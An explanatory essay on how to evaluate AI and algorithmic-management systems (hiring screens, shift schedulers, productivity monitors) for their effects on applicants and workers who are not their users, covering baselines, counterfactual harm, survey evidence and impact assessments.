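# Evaluating AI systems for their effects on people other than their users

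## The people an AI system is used on, and why ordinary tests can miss them

Evaluations of AI systems measure how well a system performs or how it affects people. Many focus on the user, testing, for example, whether a chatbot answers a question correctly or whether a coding assistant saves time. But some systems have their largest effects on other people. When an employer buys software that scores job applications, the scores can affect which applicants are hired. When a warehouse company installs software that logs how fast each packer works, a packer's job may depend on the log. Research on these effects, both good and bad, is spread across computer science, labour economics, occupational health and law.

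Much of this software is called algorithmic management, meaning software, with or without AI, that fully or partly does a manager's tasks, such as allocating work, scheduling, and monitoring and evaluating staff. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, by the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), cites a European Union survey of October 2026 in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

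Three imagined but ordinary cases show who stands where.

| System | Vendor | Operator | User | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screen: scores job applications | Recruitment-software company | Bank with vacancies | Recruiter who reads the scores and picks whom to interview | Applicants |
| Shift scheduler: forecasts customer numbers and drafts the rota | Workforce-planning company | Supermarket chain | Store manager who approves the rota | Shop staff |
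| Productivity monitor: logs each worker's pace and pauses | Maker of the scanners and tracking software | Warehouse company | Team leader who acts on the log | Packers |

The vendor builds the system and sells or leases it. The operator, normally the buyer, is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets its purpose. The user, usually an employee of the operator, gives the system its task or acts on its output. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the vendor is a "provider" and the operator a "deployer", meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. One organisation can hold both roles, as when a bank builds its own system for screening job applicants and puts it into service under its own name. Nobody outside the bank then has a commercial reason to test the system.

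### Who counts as an affected person

An affected person is someone whose life or work changes because of an AI system that they do not control and that the operator did not deploy to serve them. The change can be good or bad, so the term covers both the applicants a hiring screen selects and those it rejects. "To serve" refers to the operator's purpose, so a packer who happens to benefit from a monitoring system is still an affected person. "Control" means the power to decide what the system is for, change its settings or replace it. The EU AI Act also recognises this category, and Article 2 lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies.

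The three cases in the table are easy. Others strain the definition.

A job applicant interviewed by a bank's AI system is an affected person, even though she talks to it for half an hour and so looks like a user. The bank chose the questions and the recruiter receives the assessment, so she neither sets the task nor acts on the result. Whether someone interacts with a system is therefore a poor guide to whether it serves them. This matters in practice because a vendor can ask applicants whether they found the interview pleasant and report the answers as user satisfaction. A pleasant interview is worth something to the applicant, but she can't tell from it whether the assessment was fair.

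A ride-hailing driver can be both a user of an app and a person affected by it. *Platform work*, a topic page from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, distinguishes the client, the platform's algorithm that manages the assignment, and the person who provides the work. The driver is a user because she acts on the app's output every few minutes. She is also an affected person, because the platform decides how the app allocates rides and rates drivers, and she can refuse those functions only by giving up the work. It makes sense to apply the definition to each function separately, since route guidance serves her but ride allocation puts the interests of the platform and its clients ahead of hers. Eurofound also distinguishes platforms with rigid monitoring and little worker autonomy from those where client and worker negotiate. A freelance translator who picks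 her clients on a platform of the second kind is much more like an ordinary customer of a matching service.

An AI tool can monitor the manager who uses it. A warehouse team leader uses it to check each packer's pace, while his superior sees the team's average next to his name. He is therefore both a user of the tool and a person it is used on. If he is surveyed about whether the tool is useful, his answer will reflect both positions, and he may not be able to separate them.

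*A worker's family.* The cashier's daughter has no account with the scheduler and appears nowhere in its data, but her life changes when it moves her mother's shifts to Saturday evenings. She meets every part of the definition. Her case is also plausible, since Aloisi and De Stefano mention a Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring to work–family conflict, job strain and exhaustion.

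The family case shows a weakness in the definition, which sets no limit on who counts as affected. It covers both the babysitter and the shopper who queues because the scheduler left only one till open. An evaluator has to set a limit and should state it. One workable rule is to include anyone whose life the system's output changes, if the evaluator can explain how the change comes about and measure it. Under this rule, a study of the scheduler would include the daughter but probably not the babysitter.

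### Kinds of evaluation

Five kinds of evaluation come up repeatedly. A *benchmark* runs a system on a fixed set of tasks and scores its outputs, for instance by comparing a hiring screen's ratings of 5,000 old applications with experienced recruiters' ratings. A *user study* observes or questions people while they work with the system, such as recruiters who sort applications with and without the scores. An *audit* checks a system or its records against a stated criterion. The auditor, who may work inside or outside the organisation, might compute what share of men and of women the screen recommends. An *impact assessment* is a documented procedure for identifying, rating and planning for a system's effects on people, usually begun before deployment. A *study of real outcomes* follows what happens to people once the system is running (job offers, earnings, sick leave) and compares it with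 a baseline, such as what happened under the rota that the store manager used to draw up by hand.

Two frameworks sort these methods by how much they examine beyond the system itself. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind report, proposes three layers. Capability evaluations test the system and its technical parts in isolation. Human interaction evaluations examine what happens to people who interact with the system or encounter its outputs, including whether it works equally well for different groups. Systemic impact evaluations examine effects on the institutions, economies and natural environments around the system. For the hiring screen, checking whether scores agree with expert ratings is a capability evaluation, studying whether recruiters defer too readily to the scores is a human interaction evaluation,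 and measuring changes in who gets jobs at banks across a city is a systemic impact evaluation. The layers are not ranked by importance, and different teams can work on them at the same time.

The same report's researchers collected every safety evaluation they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, for generative systems, which produce text, images, audio or video. Most were at the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Socioeconomic harms were among the least covered areas. Better-covered areas also had gaps. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyped images of a group, 17% dealt with binary gender and occupation, while religion, age and social class went largely untested. These counts are now three years old, and they exclude non-generative hiring classifiers, schedulers and monitors. They are a useful record of what one research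 community had tested, but only suggestive about workplace software.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint two years later in *Reality Check*. They define first-order effects as a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects as longer-term impacts that may follow from deployment, and third-order effects as broader changes that may result from AI's role in society. Benchmarks address only first-order effects, though user tests and checks of vendors' promises can reach some second-order effects. For the rest, they look to programme evaluation, the methods social scientists use to judge whether a policy or service worked. *Reality Check* is a position paper and offers no new measurements. It argues that benchmarks leave out how people interpret an output and act on it, and that no infrastructure or community is dedicated to second-order effects.

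These terms fit the hiring screen fairly well. The score is a first-order effect, and six extra months of unemployment are a second-order one. If people with unusual careers stop applying to banks at all, that is a third-order effect. A rejection email that arrives the next morning is harder to classify, since it is neither an output of the screen nor a long-term impact. It makes most sense to count it as second-order, because a recruiter had to act on the score before anyone sent the email.

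Both frameworks measure how far a study looks beyond the AI system itself, but a study can look far beyond the system and still consider only its buyer, missing the people in the right-hand column of the table. The sample questions that Schwartz and colleagues attach to the different methods include whether a summary provides value for users, whether a system classifies output as the vendor claims, and whether AI assistants improve the quality of work. A supermarket chain could answer all of these about its scheduler and learn nothing about how it affects cashiers' evenings. The field tests they recommend can also miss such people, since these tests recruit hundreds or thousands of people to interact with a system over several sessions, and a packer under a productivity monitor does not interact with it in that sense. Their paper offers a partial remedy by describing a procedure from the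 Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for data science and AI. The procedure first identifies the groups a system is most likely to harm, then sets how closely to involve them by the size of the risk.

### The argument that tests for buyers miss other people

The case for separate evaluation can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The tests that vendors and operators ordinarily run measure what the buyer or the user wants from the system.
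2. What the buyer or user wants can conflict with the interests of the affected person.
3. The affected person cannot switch to another product.
4. So a system can pass its tests and still harm people, and the market will not reliably correct it.

An AI system can harm the people it is used on and still get good test results if their interests conflict with its users' interests and the tests don't measure the harm. The harm would last because those people can't switch to another system. If a recruiter at a bank dislikes a hiring tool and complains, the bank can cancel its contract and the vendor loses money, but a job applicant who dislikes the tool has no contract to cancel.

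An example with invented numbers shows how a test can miss an effect on applicants. A thousand people apply to the bank, and 200 of them could do the job well. The screen recommends 50 people, 45 of whom could do it well. Its precision, the share of recommended people who are suitable, is 45/50, or 90%, which would satisfy a recruiter with 20 posts to fill. With only 50 recommendations, most of the suitable applicants would miss out however the bank chose. But if 60 of the 200 have a gap in their employment history, the screen might recommend none of them. A choice that ignored the gap would have put about 13 or 14 of them among the 45 (45 × 60/200 = 13.5). Precision is 90% in both cases, so the bank would see the difference only if it counted recommendations by group, which it doesn't need to do to fill its posts.

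Tests usually measure what the buyer of an AI system wants measured, but not always. The 83 evaluations of representation harms in the DeepMind survey concern the people a system depicts, who are often not its users. Some buyers also want tests for discrimination because it is a legal risk to them. The direct evidence that tests usually follow the buyer's wants comes from generative AI. For schedulers and monitors, the claim rests more on incentives, since whoever pays for a test tends to choose what it measures.

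**Do the interests really conflict?** A warehouse company that drives its packers too hard loses work to resignations and sick days and has to train replacements, so it has a selfish reason to care about strain. There is also evidence that stable shifts benefit both employers and workers. The objection that their interests align is a good one when harm to workers also hurts the same employer, fairly soon and in a form that somebody records. It is weaker when workers are cheap to replace, or when the damage appears years later or at home. It has almost no force for rejected applicants, because a bank that turns away an excellent candidate never sees her work and so never observes what it lost.

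A related objection is that some systems help everyone. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), suggests that workers may gain from more consistent and objective decisions by their managers. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, workers in manufacturing and finance who work with AI tend to be positive about its impact on their performance and working conditions. Those workers are mostly users, however, so their views are weak evidence of how AI affects the people it scores. The objection doesn't refute the premise, which is only that interests *can* conflict, but it does limit what we can infer. If a vendor tested its scheduler for the supermarket's benefit, we can conclude that the effects on cashiers are unknown, but not that they are bad.

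People can avoid an AI system that an employer uses on them, but only by giving up a job or a chance at one. An applicant can apply elsewhere, a packer can resign, and a driver can work for two platforms, but changing employers is a drastic way to show a vendor that its software is unwelcome. Workers can also object as a group before the purchase. When the OECD asked firms without algorithmic management why they had none, high cost ranked first in every country. Staff resistance ranked second in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, while a lack of skills ranked second in the United States. So employees in some countries do influence what their employer buys. Applicants have no comparable influence because they mostly never meet one another.

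The law already protects these people in part. Aloisi and De Stefano, who want more legislation, find gaps between the European rules. The Platform Work Directive has safeguards on human oversight and the review of automated decisions, but only for platform work. The AI Act requires oversight and transparency for certain employment systems it treats as high-risk, but it does not cover tools outside its definition of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation governs personal data, and a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The high-risk duties have also been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. A timeline in European Parliament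 Research's *AI Act* (2025), revised in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

Law nevertheless seems to matter a good deal. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from OECD data that 67% of American firms use software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in four European countries, and writes that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. The OECD's own brief is more cautious and lists regulation alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and the strength of social dialogue. Firms may also lack such tools because they have digitalised less, as may be the case in Japan, where the figure is 1%. On balance, the objection shows that affected people have some protection, at least in Europe. The effects on them still need to be measured, because a lawful scheduling system may either improve or damage cashiers' lives.

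### Asking managers about effects on workers

The easiest way to learn what a system does to workers is to ask the organisation that operates it. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) describes an OECD employer survey that did this. According to the OECD's brief, the survey gave the first representative cross-country data on how many firms have adopted algorithmic management tools. The polling company Ipsos carried out the fieldwork between June and August 2024, according to Stan. The survey questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms, in workplaces of 20 or more people, in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

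Few managers would use the phrase "algorithmic management", so the survey asked them about 15 concrete uses, in three groups. Instruction tools allocate schedules, activities or clients, or tell people how to do a task. Monitoring tools record data such as working time, speed, location, fatigue, or the content and tone of calls and emails. Evaluation tools set targets, reward or sanction performance, or keep a leaderboard. A firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one of the 15.

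By that measure, 90% of American firms had adopted the tools, compared with 81% of French firms, 78% of both German and Spanish firms, 76% of Italian firms and 40% of Japanese firms. The countries differ more in what the tools do.

| Share of firms with at least one tool that… | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| does any of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
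| monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanctions poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |
| monitors the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | 8% |

More than three-quarters of American managers said their firm had ten or more of the tools. European firms typically had three to five, and Japanese firms that used any most often had one.

Sixty per cent of managers said that the tools had improved their own decisions, crediting better information, greater speed and more autonomy. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used the tools reported at least one problem. These problems included unclear accountability after a wrong decision (28%), an inability to follow the software's logic (27%) and inadequate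 protection of workers' physical and mental health (27%).

These last figures deserve some weight, because managers have little reason to exaggerate the faults of tools they like. More than a quarter of them see workers' health as poorly protected, which is enough to justify a proper study. But the 27% is the share of managers who noticed a problem, and their answers cannot be used to estimate how many workers were harmed or how badly. The survey also has no baseline. Managers who believe their decisions have improved are comparing them with their memory of earlier ones, and nobody checked either set against what happened to the staff.

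The OECD notes that its broad definition raises the adoption rates. A French shop with rota software counts the same as an American call centre that analyses tone of voice, and many of the tools contain no AI. The rates also measure the share of firms, not workers. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* summarises a European Commission survey of more than 70,000 workers in 2024 and 2025, in which algorithmic management reached about a quarter of the workforce. This is compatible with the OECD's figure of 79% of firms, because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses one tool for a few employees, and the OECD left out the smallest workplaces.

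Managers' accounts of their own safeguards are even harder to take at face value. Nearly 90% said that their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits, impact assessments or a complaints channel, and almost two-thirds said that the firm consulted workers. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in its statement *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these consultations mainly involved managers. TUAC has an interest in the matter, but it is citing the survey. The OECD calls for more research on whether the measures work.

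Workers questioned directly give a more negative account. A Norwegian survey by Hilde Nagell, summarised by the think tank FEPS (Foundation for European Progressive Studies), associates algorithmic management with less autonomy, heavier workloads, lower trust and more stress, though workplace conditions made a large difference. But whether managers or workers are more optimistic depends on the question and the sample, so no fixed correction can turn a manager's answer into a worker's. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that senior executives in four countries expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, a brief of December 2026, reports the reverse pattern: most employers foresaw no AI-related cuts in the near future, while workers' worries about job security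 remained substantial. The OECD now runs paired surveys, which in 2026 covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers.

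## What counts as a harm or a benefit, and compared with what

The effect of an AI system on a person is the difference between what happens to that person with the system and what would have happened under a named baseline. For a bank's hiring software, the baseline could be screening by the recruiters who handled applications before the bank bought it. A manager's memory of earlier decisions is not a firm enough basis for this comparison. On the simplest view, a harm is an effect that leaves the person worse off, and a benefit is one that leaves them better off.

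Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the system and Y(0) for the same person's outcome under the baseline. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose the outcome is 1 for an applicant who gets an interview and 0 for one who doesn't. The effect is then 1 − 0 = 1 for an applicant whom only the software would select, 0 − 1 = −1 for an applicant whom only the recruiters would select, and 0 for anyone who would get the same answer from both.

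Only one of these outcomes happens. Once the bank has turned an applicant down, nobody can observe the year she would have had if it had approved her. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) treat this as a problem of missing data, which generally makes it impossible to calculate the effect on one individual. The average effect is easier to find because the average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and an evaluator can estimate those two averages from different people.

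An average effect can be zero even when an intervention harms some people and benefits others. Hernán and Robins imagine 20 members of Zeus's family who might receive heart transplants. Ten would die if all of them had the transplant and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save six others.

The same textbook explains that "the effect of aspirin" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. "The effect of the hiring screen" is just as vague, since a recruiter may follow the scores or barely look at them. Applicants also compete, so one person getting an interview can mean that another doesn't. An evaluation therefore has to compare outcomes across the whole pool when the model screens everyone with outcomes when recruiters do.

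### Confounding and random assignment

Suppose a supermarket chain installs its scheduler in the busiest stores first. Staff in busy stores already resign more often, so anyone comparing stores with and without the scheduler would blame the software for resignations caused by the crowds. This is confounding, in which another factor, here the number of customers, influences both who gets the system and what happens to them. The chain could compare only stores with similar numbers of customers, but it can't match stores on factors it never recorded, such as a bad-tempered manager.

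Random assignment solves this. If the chain draws lots to decide which 50 of its 100 stores get the scheduler, the choice doesn't depend on customers, tempers or anything else. The two groups then differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the number of stores grows. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) states the formal condition that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment must be independent of their potential outcomes. A randomised experiment meets this condition by design, but researchers studying existing records have to assume it holds.

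Hiring records also don't show how applicants rejected without an interview would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used 88,666 applications to a large American company to test whether a model could choose interviewees better than the company's recruiters, who had rejected 95% of applicants without an interview. When a model picked one of those applicants, the researchers estimated the missing result from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. That works only if the recruiters weren't acting on information missing from the data, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw little beyond a standardised form. As a further check, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to stricter or more lenient screeners. They still write that the ideal comparison would have randomised the screening method itself.

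### Four baselines for one model

Li and colleagues tested two models. The ordinary one learns from past hiring results and picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The exploring one also raises an applicant's score when that prediction is uncertain, so it favours kinds of applicants the company has rarely interviewed and could learn about.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Hires per 100 interviews | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
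|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10 | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32 | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27 | 24.3% |

The verdict on the ordinary model depends on what we compare it with.

Compared with the previous human process, the model triples the number of hires per interview and cuts the share of interviews that go to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half.

If the company did no screening and drew interviewees by lot, about 13% would be Black or Hispanic, the same as their share of applications. Both the model and the recruiters select a smaller share. Nobody knows how many hires a lottery would produce, but it might not be far below the recruiters' 10, because the interviewees recruiters were most likely to pick were no more likely than the others to get the job.

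*The best available alternative.* The ordinary model produces 5 more hires per 100 interviews than the exploring model, but gives a far smaller share of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model achieves about three-quarters of the ordinary model's improvement in hires over the recruiters, while raising these applicants' share of interviews. A company that compared the ordinary model only with the recruiters might have concluded that it couldn't improve hiring without reducing that share.

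One baseline is a minimum standard of rights, such as a rule against scoring people by race. Both models fail that rule because they take race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, including the model that selects the most Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. A version of the exploring model without those inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

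For an operator deciding whether to switch back, the previous process is the natural baseline, but it is easy to improve on if it was bad. The best available alternative is a more demanding baseline, and it changes over time, so a system that once compared well can later compare badly without changing. A minimum standard catches systems that improve on something terrible but are still inadequate. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes theories that define harm as being worse off from theories that define it as being badly off. A scheduler that gives cashiers two days' notice of their shifts instead of one leaves them better off, but possibly still badly off. It makes sense to report how a system compares with both the alternatives and a minimum standard, and to choose the baselines before seeing the results, since an operator who chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering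 one.

### Losses behind a net gain

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 300 are qualified. Human screeners would advance 100 people to the next round, 60 of them qualified. A model would also advance 100, 70 of them qualified. The 300 qualified applicants divide as follows.

| | Model advances | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans advance | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Humans refuse | 35 | 205 | 240 |
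| Total | 70 | 230 | 300 |

The qualified group gains 10 places, an average effect of 10/300, or about 3.3 percentage points. This is a net gain, since 25 qualified people lose a place that the humans would have given them and 35 other qualified people get one that the humans would not have given them. Across all 1,000 applicants, the average effect on advancing is zero, because there are 100 places either way and the model changes only who gets them.

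A randomised trial would show that 20% of qualified applicants advance under the humans and 23.3% under the model, but it would not reveal the 25. The model might keep all 60 of the humans' choices and add 10, in which case no qualified person loses, or it might replace all 60. Kallus calls the share of people who lose the "fraction negatively affected", and proves the tightest bounds the data can place on it. If p₀ is the success rate under the baseline and p₁ the rate with the system, the share lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). Here that is between 0 and 20%, or 0 to 60 people.

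Information about the applicants can narrow the range. Suppose 60 of the 300 have a gap in their employment history, and the humans advance 12 of these while the model advances none. Then at least 12 people must have lost out. Kallus found something similar in data from an experiment on counselling for unemployed people in France. A switch from private to public counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months, but when he accounted for jobseekers' characteristics, the data showed that the switch would also have hurt some of them.

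In screening, unlike in medicine, the humans and the model can both judge the same 1,000 applications while only one set of decisions takes effect. The evaluator can then count the 25 qualified applicants whom the humans passed and the model dropped. This works for the screening decision but not for the jobs and earnings that follow it. It also needs a control, because human screeners disagree with one another. If a second team of recruiters would also have dropped 25 of the first team's 60, the model changes qualified applicants' chances no more than a change of staff would.

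Some researchers want to count these losses separately from the gains. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two medical treatments with the same average effect. One causes no deaths among patients who would have recovered untreated, while the other causes such deaths in 10% of all patients. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar idea to software that advises experts. It counts the cases that an expert would get right alone but wrong with the software, and looks for settings that keep their expected share below a chosen limit. A bank could set a similar limit on the qualified people its model drops.

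A person can also gain in one way and lose in another. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) separates the routes by which a treatment acts, as when a cancer drug improves survival but has severe side effects. An AI scheduler might give a cashier more paid hours but take away her free evenings, and a single total would not show either effect.

*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of this approach, argues that such counts often need assumptions that nobody can test. It also uses an example from tuberculosis treatment to show that the counts can rank three or more options in a circle. The same can happen with three invented rotas, scored by free evenings a week.

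| | Rota A | Rota B | Rota C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cashier | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second cashier | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third cashier | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Moving from A to B leaves two of the three cashiers worse off, and so does moving from B to C or from C back to A. A manager who only minimised the number of losers would therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The count of losers is worth reporting, but it isn't enough on its own to choose a system.

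### Has the model harmed the 25?

On a welfare-based account, the answer is yes. Hanna (2015) sets out this account in *Harm*, where an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off without it. The 25 would have advanced if the bank had kept its human screeners, so the switch harmed them if advancing would have made them better off. This account is convenient for evaluators because it uses the same comparison as Y(1) − Y(0).

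Critics object that this account counts too much as harm. A stranger who doesn't give you money leaves you worse off than if he had, but he hasn't harmed you, and the bank arguably just declined to give the 25 something that was never theirs. The account can also count too little. If the bank would otherwise have bought a rival model that refused the same 25, they would have been no better off, so they don't count as harmed. Unruh argues that comparing people with how they were before is more plausible. On that comparison, the 25 have lost little, since they had no place before they applied, while a cashier whose free evenings disappear has lost something she had.

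Under the welfare-based answer, the 35 also have a complaint if the bank keeps its human screeners. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary idea of harm against the philosopher Alastair Norcross's view that an act is only ever better or worse for someone than a stated alternative, and never simply harmful. Evaluators don't need to settle the dispute, because they have to name a baseline anyway. Norcross's wording is still safer for a results table, because "worse for 25 people than human screening" is accurate, while "harmed 25 people" makes it easy to forget the 35.

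On a rights-based answer, the model wrongs an applicant only if it denies her something she is entitled to, such as a decision based on accurate information and free of discrimination. Being refused does not wrong her by itself. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill observes that whoever wins a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others", and he regards such losses as often legitimate. This answer also changes which applicants have a complaint. If the model marks applicants down for a career gap caused by illness, it may wrong some of the 205 whom the humans would have refused too, while most of the 25 have no complaint. But people disagree about what applicants are entitled to, and a bank that can't explain a score can't show that it respected anyone's rights. A lawful system could also pass this test while leaving thousands of people worse off.

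A distributional answer depends on who the 25 and the 35 are. If the 25 have been out of work for a year and the 35 already have good jobs, the places may have gone to people who need them less. The qualified applicants lose overall if a place is worth more than 1.4 times as much to each of the 25 as to each of the 35 (35/25 = 1.4). But somebody has to choose how much weight to give each applicant's gain, and the bank rarely knows enough about applicants' lives to do it well. Adding up weighted gains also doesn't show whether the bank treated each of the 25 fairly.

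The most defensible view is probably that the 25 have suffered a loss, but that the loss alone gives them no claim against the bank. If it did, the 35 could make the same claim. The 25 do have a claim if the model refused them for a bad reason. To find out, an evaluator needs to know who they are and why they scored badly, and the net gain of 10 doesn't show either.

### Reported and observed harm

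Reported harm is what people say a system has done to them, usually in a survey or interview. Observed harm is what appears in records or behaviour, such as lower pay, sick leave or resignations. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI systems' ethical qualities from 257 computing articles, and its categories distinguish what people report from what they do. Most of the measures assessed a model or its output, and only a quarter assessed how people interact with the output. The paper found little documentation of how the measures relate to harm that people experience.

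Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* how much reports and records can differ. They built a workplace in the video game Minecraft, where 382 people worked in ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated every worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined a bonus of $0, $0.20 or $0.50.

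The experimenters assigned workers to managers at random. In two conditions the manager was another player, who either decided alone or first received a recommendation from an AI. In two others an AI program rated workers using data on their behaviour in the game. Workers knew whether their manager was a human or an AI, but those with a human manager couldn't see whether an AI was advising that person. Before learning their rating, they answered four questions on enjoyment, effort, pressure and autonomy, which together measured motivation. After learning it, they answered six more on whether the procedure and the result were fair. All answers used a five-point scale.

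The AI manager gave systematically lower ratings and cut pay by 40%, yet motivation and perceived fairness did not decline. Dong and colleagues attribute this to people reacting less emotionally to an AI's judgement than to a person's, and warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

The stakes in the experiment were small, since everyone received a fixed fee of $7.80 for a 40-minute study and the cut came out of bonuses worth cents. The workers were 26 years old on average, 70% of them were men, and all had a Minecraft account. People may not mind a cut in a game that they would resent in their monthly wage. The AI followed evaluation principles that humans had defined, so the difference in pay may have arisen because the human managers were generous rather than because the AI was harsh. The experiment therefore shows that workers earned less than they would have under a human, but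 doesn't establish whether they earned less than they deserved.

Even so, the result is a strong reason for caution about satisfaction surveys. If the experimenters had asked only about motivation and fairness, they would have concluded that the AI manager made no difference. They found the loss by comparing pay across the conditions. No worker could have reported it, because none saw what the other kind of manager would have paid. A survey of a warehouse's packers has the same weakness, since many packers who work with the productivity monitor can only guess what the job would be like without it.

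People don't always react so mildly to AI evaluation. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food bank, and told them that either people or an AI would judge the results. Among volunteers less committed to the cause, those who expected an AI judge spent 12–14% less time writing. The volunteers also rated AI evaluation as less fair and less transparent before it had judged anything. The reactions may differ because software can track progress towards a pickaxe, while the appeal of a message is a matter of taste. Fairness ratings and pay records are poor substitutes for each other, since people in the pickaxe experiment lost pay without reporting unfairness, whereas the volunteers reported unfairness before they had lost anything.

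One response is to judge lives by an objective list. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" based on the capabilities approach of the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. It assesses what people are able to do and be, including their bodily health and freedom of affiliation. An evaluator using such a list can count damage that people have grown used to, but may also overrule what they say about their own lives. For example, a cashier may like working on Saturday evenings because her sister is free to look after the children, and some of the Minecraft workers might knowingly accept a smaller bonus to avoid being judged by another player.

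People may say they prefer an AI system without knowing how they would have fared under the alternative. An evaluator can often test whether this affects their answers by giving them the comparison and asking again. If packers managed by software learn that they would have earned more under a human team leader and still prefer the software, the evaluator has good reason to believe them. If many change their minds, their first answers mostly reflected a lack of information.

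## Impact assessments

Pay records and surveys show how a system has affected people only after an operator starts using it. An impact assessment is an attempt to predict those effects beforehand and plan for them. For example, before a bank starts using a hiring screen, an assessor might predict that applicants with career gaps will score badly, and the bank might promise that a recruiter will read their applications. A year later, an auditor could check both by counting how many of these applicants the screen recommended and finding out whether a recruiter read the rest. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit, while Canada's federal government requires an impact assessment.

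Impact assessments come from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the consequences and alternatives before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency can still go ahead after writing the statement. In 2018, the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* proposed a similar process for automated decision systems used by public agencies. Agencies would disclose which systems they had, assess them, give outside researchers access, take public comments, and let people challenge the results.

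### The parts of an assessment

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), by the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights and privacy, and identifies ten components that they all share. The right-hand column applies each component to the bank.

| Component | What someone has to settle for the hiring screen |
|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or standard gives the assessment authority |
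| Actors and forum | Who answers for the screen, and to whom |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment, such as a purchase or a new model |
| Time frame | Whether the work stops at launch or continues |
| Public access | Which parts applicants and journalists can read |
| Public consultation | Whose views the bank must hear |
| Method | How the assessors gather and weigh evidence |
| Assessors | Whether bank staff, the vendor or outsiders do the work |
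| Impact | Which measurable effects count |
| Harms and redress | What applicants could lose, and what they get if they lose it |

By 2021, several jurisdictions had adopted or proposed impact assessments for algorithms, but the report found that none adequately addressed all ten components. The forum probably matters more than the method, which tends to interest technical people most, because an accurate prediction of harm may not lead to any change if nobody outside the hiring team can demand one.

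### An impact stands in for a harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that institutions construct "impacts". Harms are varied and often hard to measure, so an institution that wants to compare systems, or make someone responsible for fixing them, chooses a quantity it can define and measure to stand in for the harm. The choice depends on who takes part and who can hold whom to account. The assessment is likely to miss harms to people who are left out of that process.

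In a hiring example from the Data & Society report, by the same five researchers, the impact might be a difference between the error rates for men and women, whereas the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. The measured impact can fall while the harm grows. In an invented case, a screening system wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men, a gap of ten percentage points. If the vendor closes the gap by making the system wrongly reject 30 of the men too, the measured impact falls to zero, but no woman is better off and the number of people wrongly rejected rises from 50 to 60.

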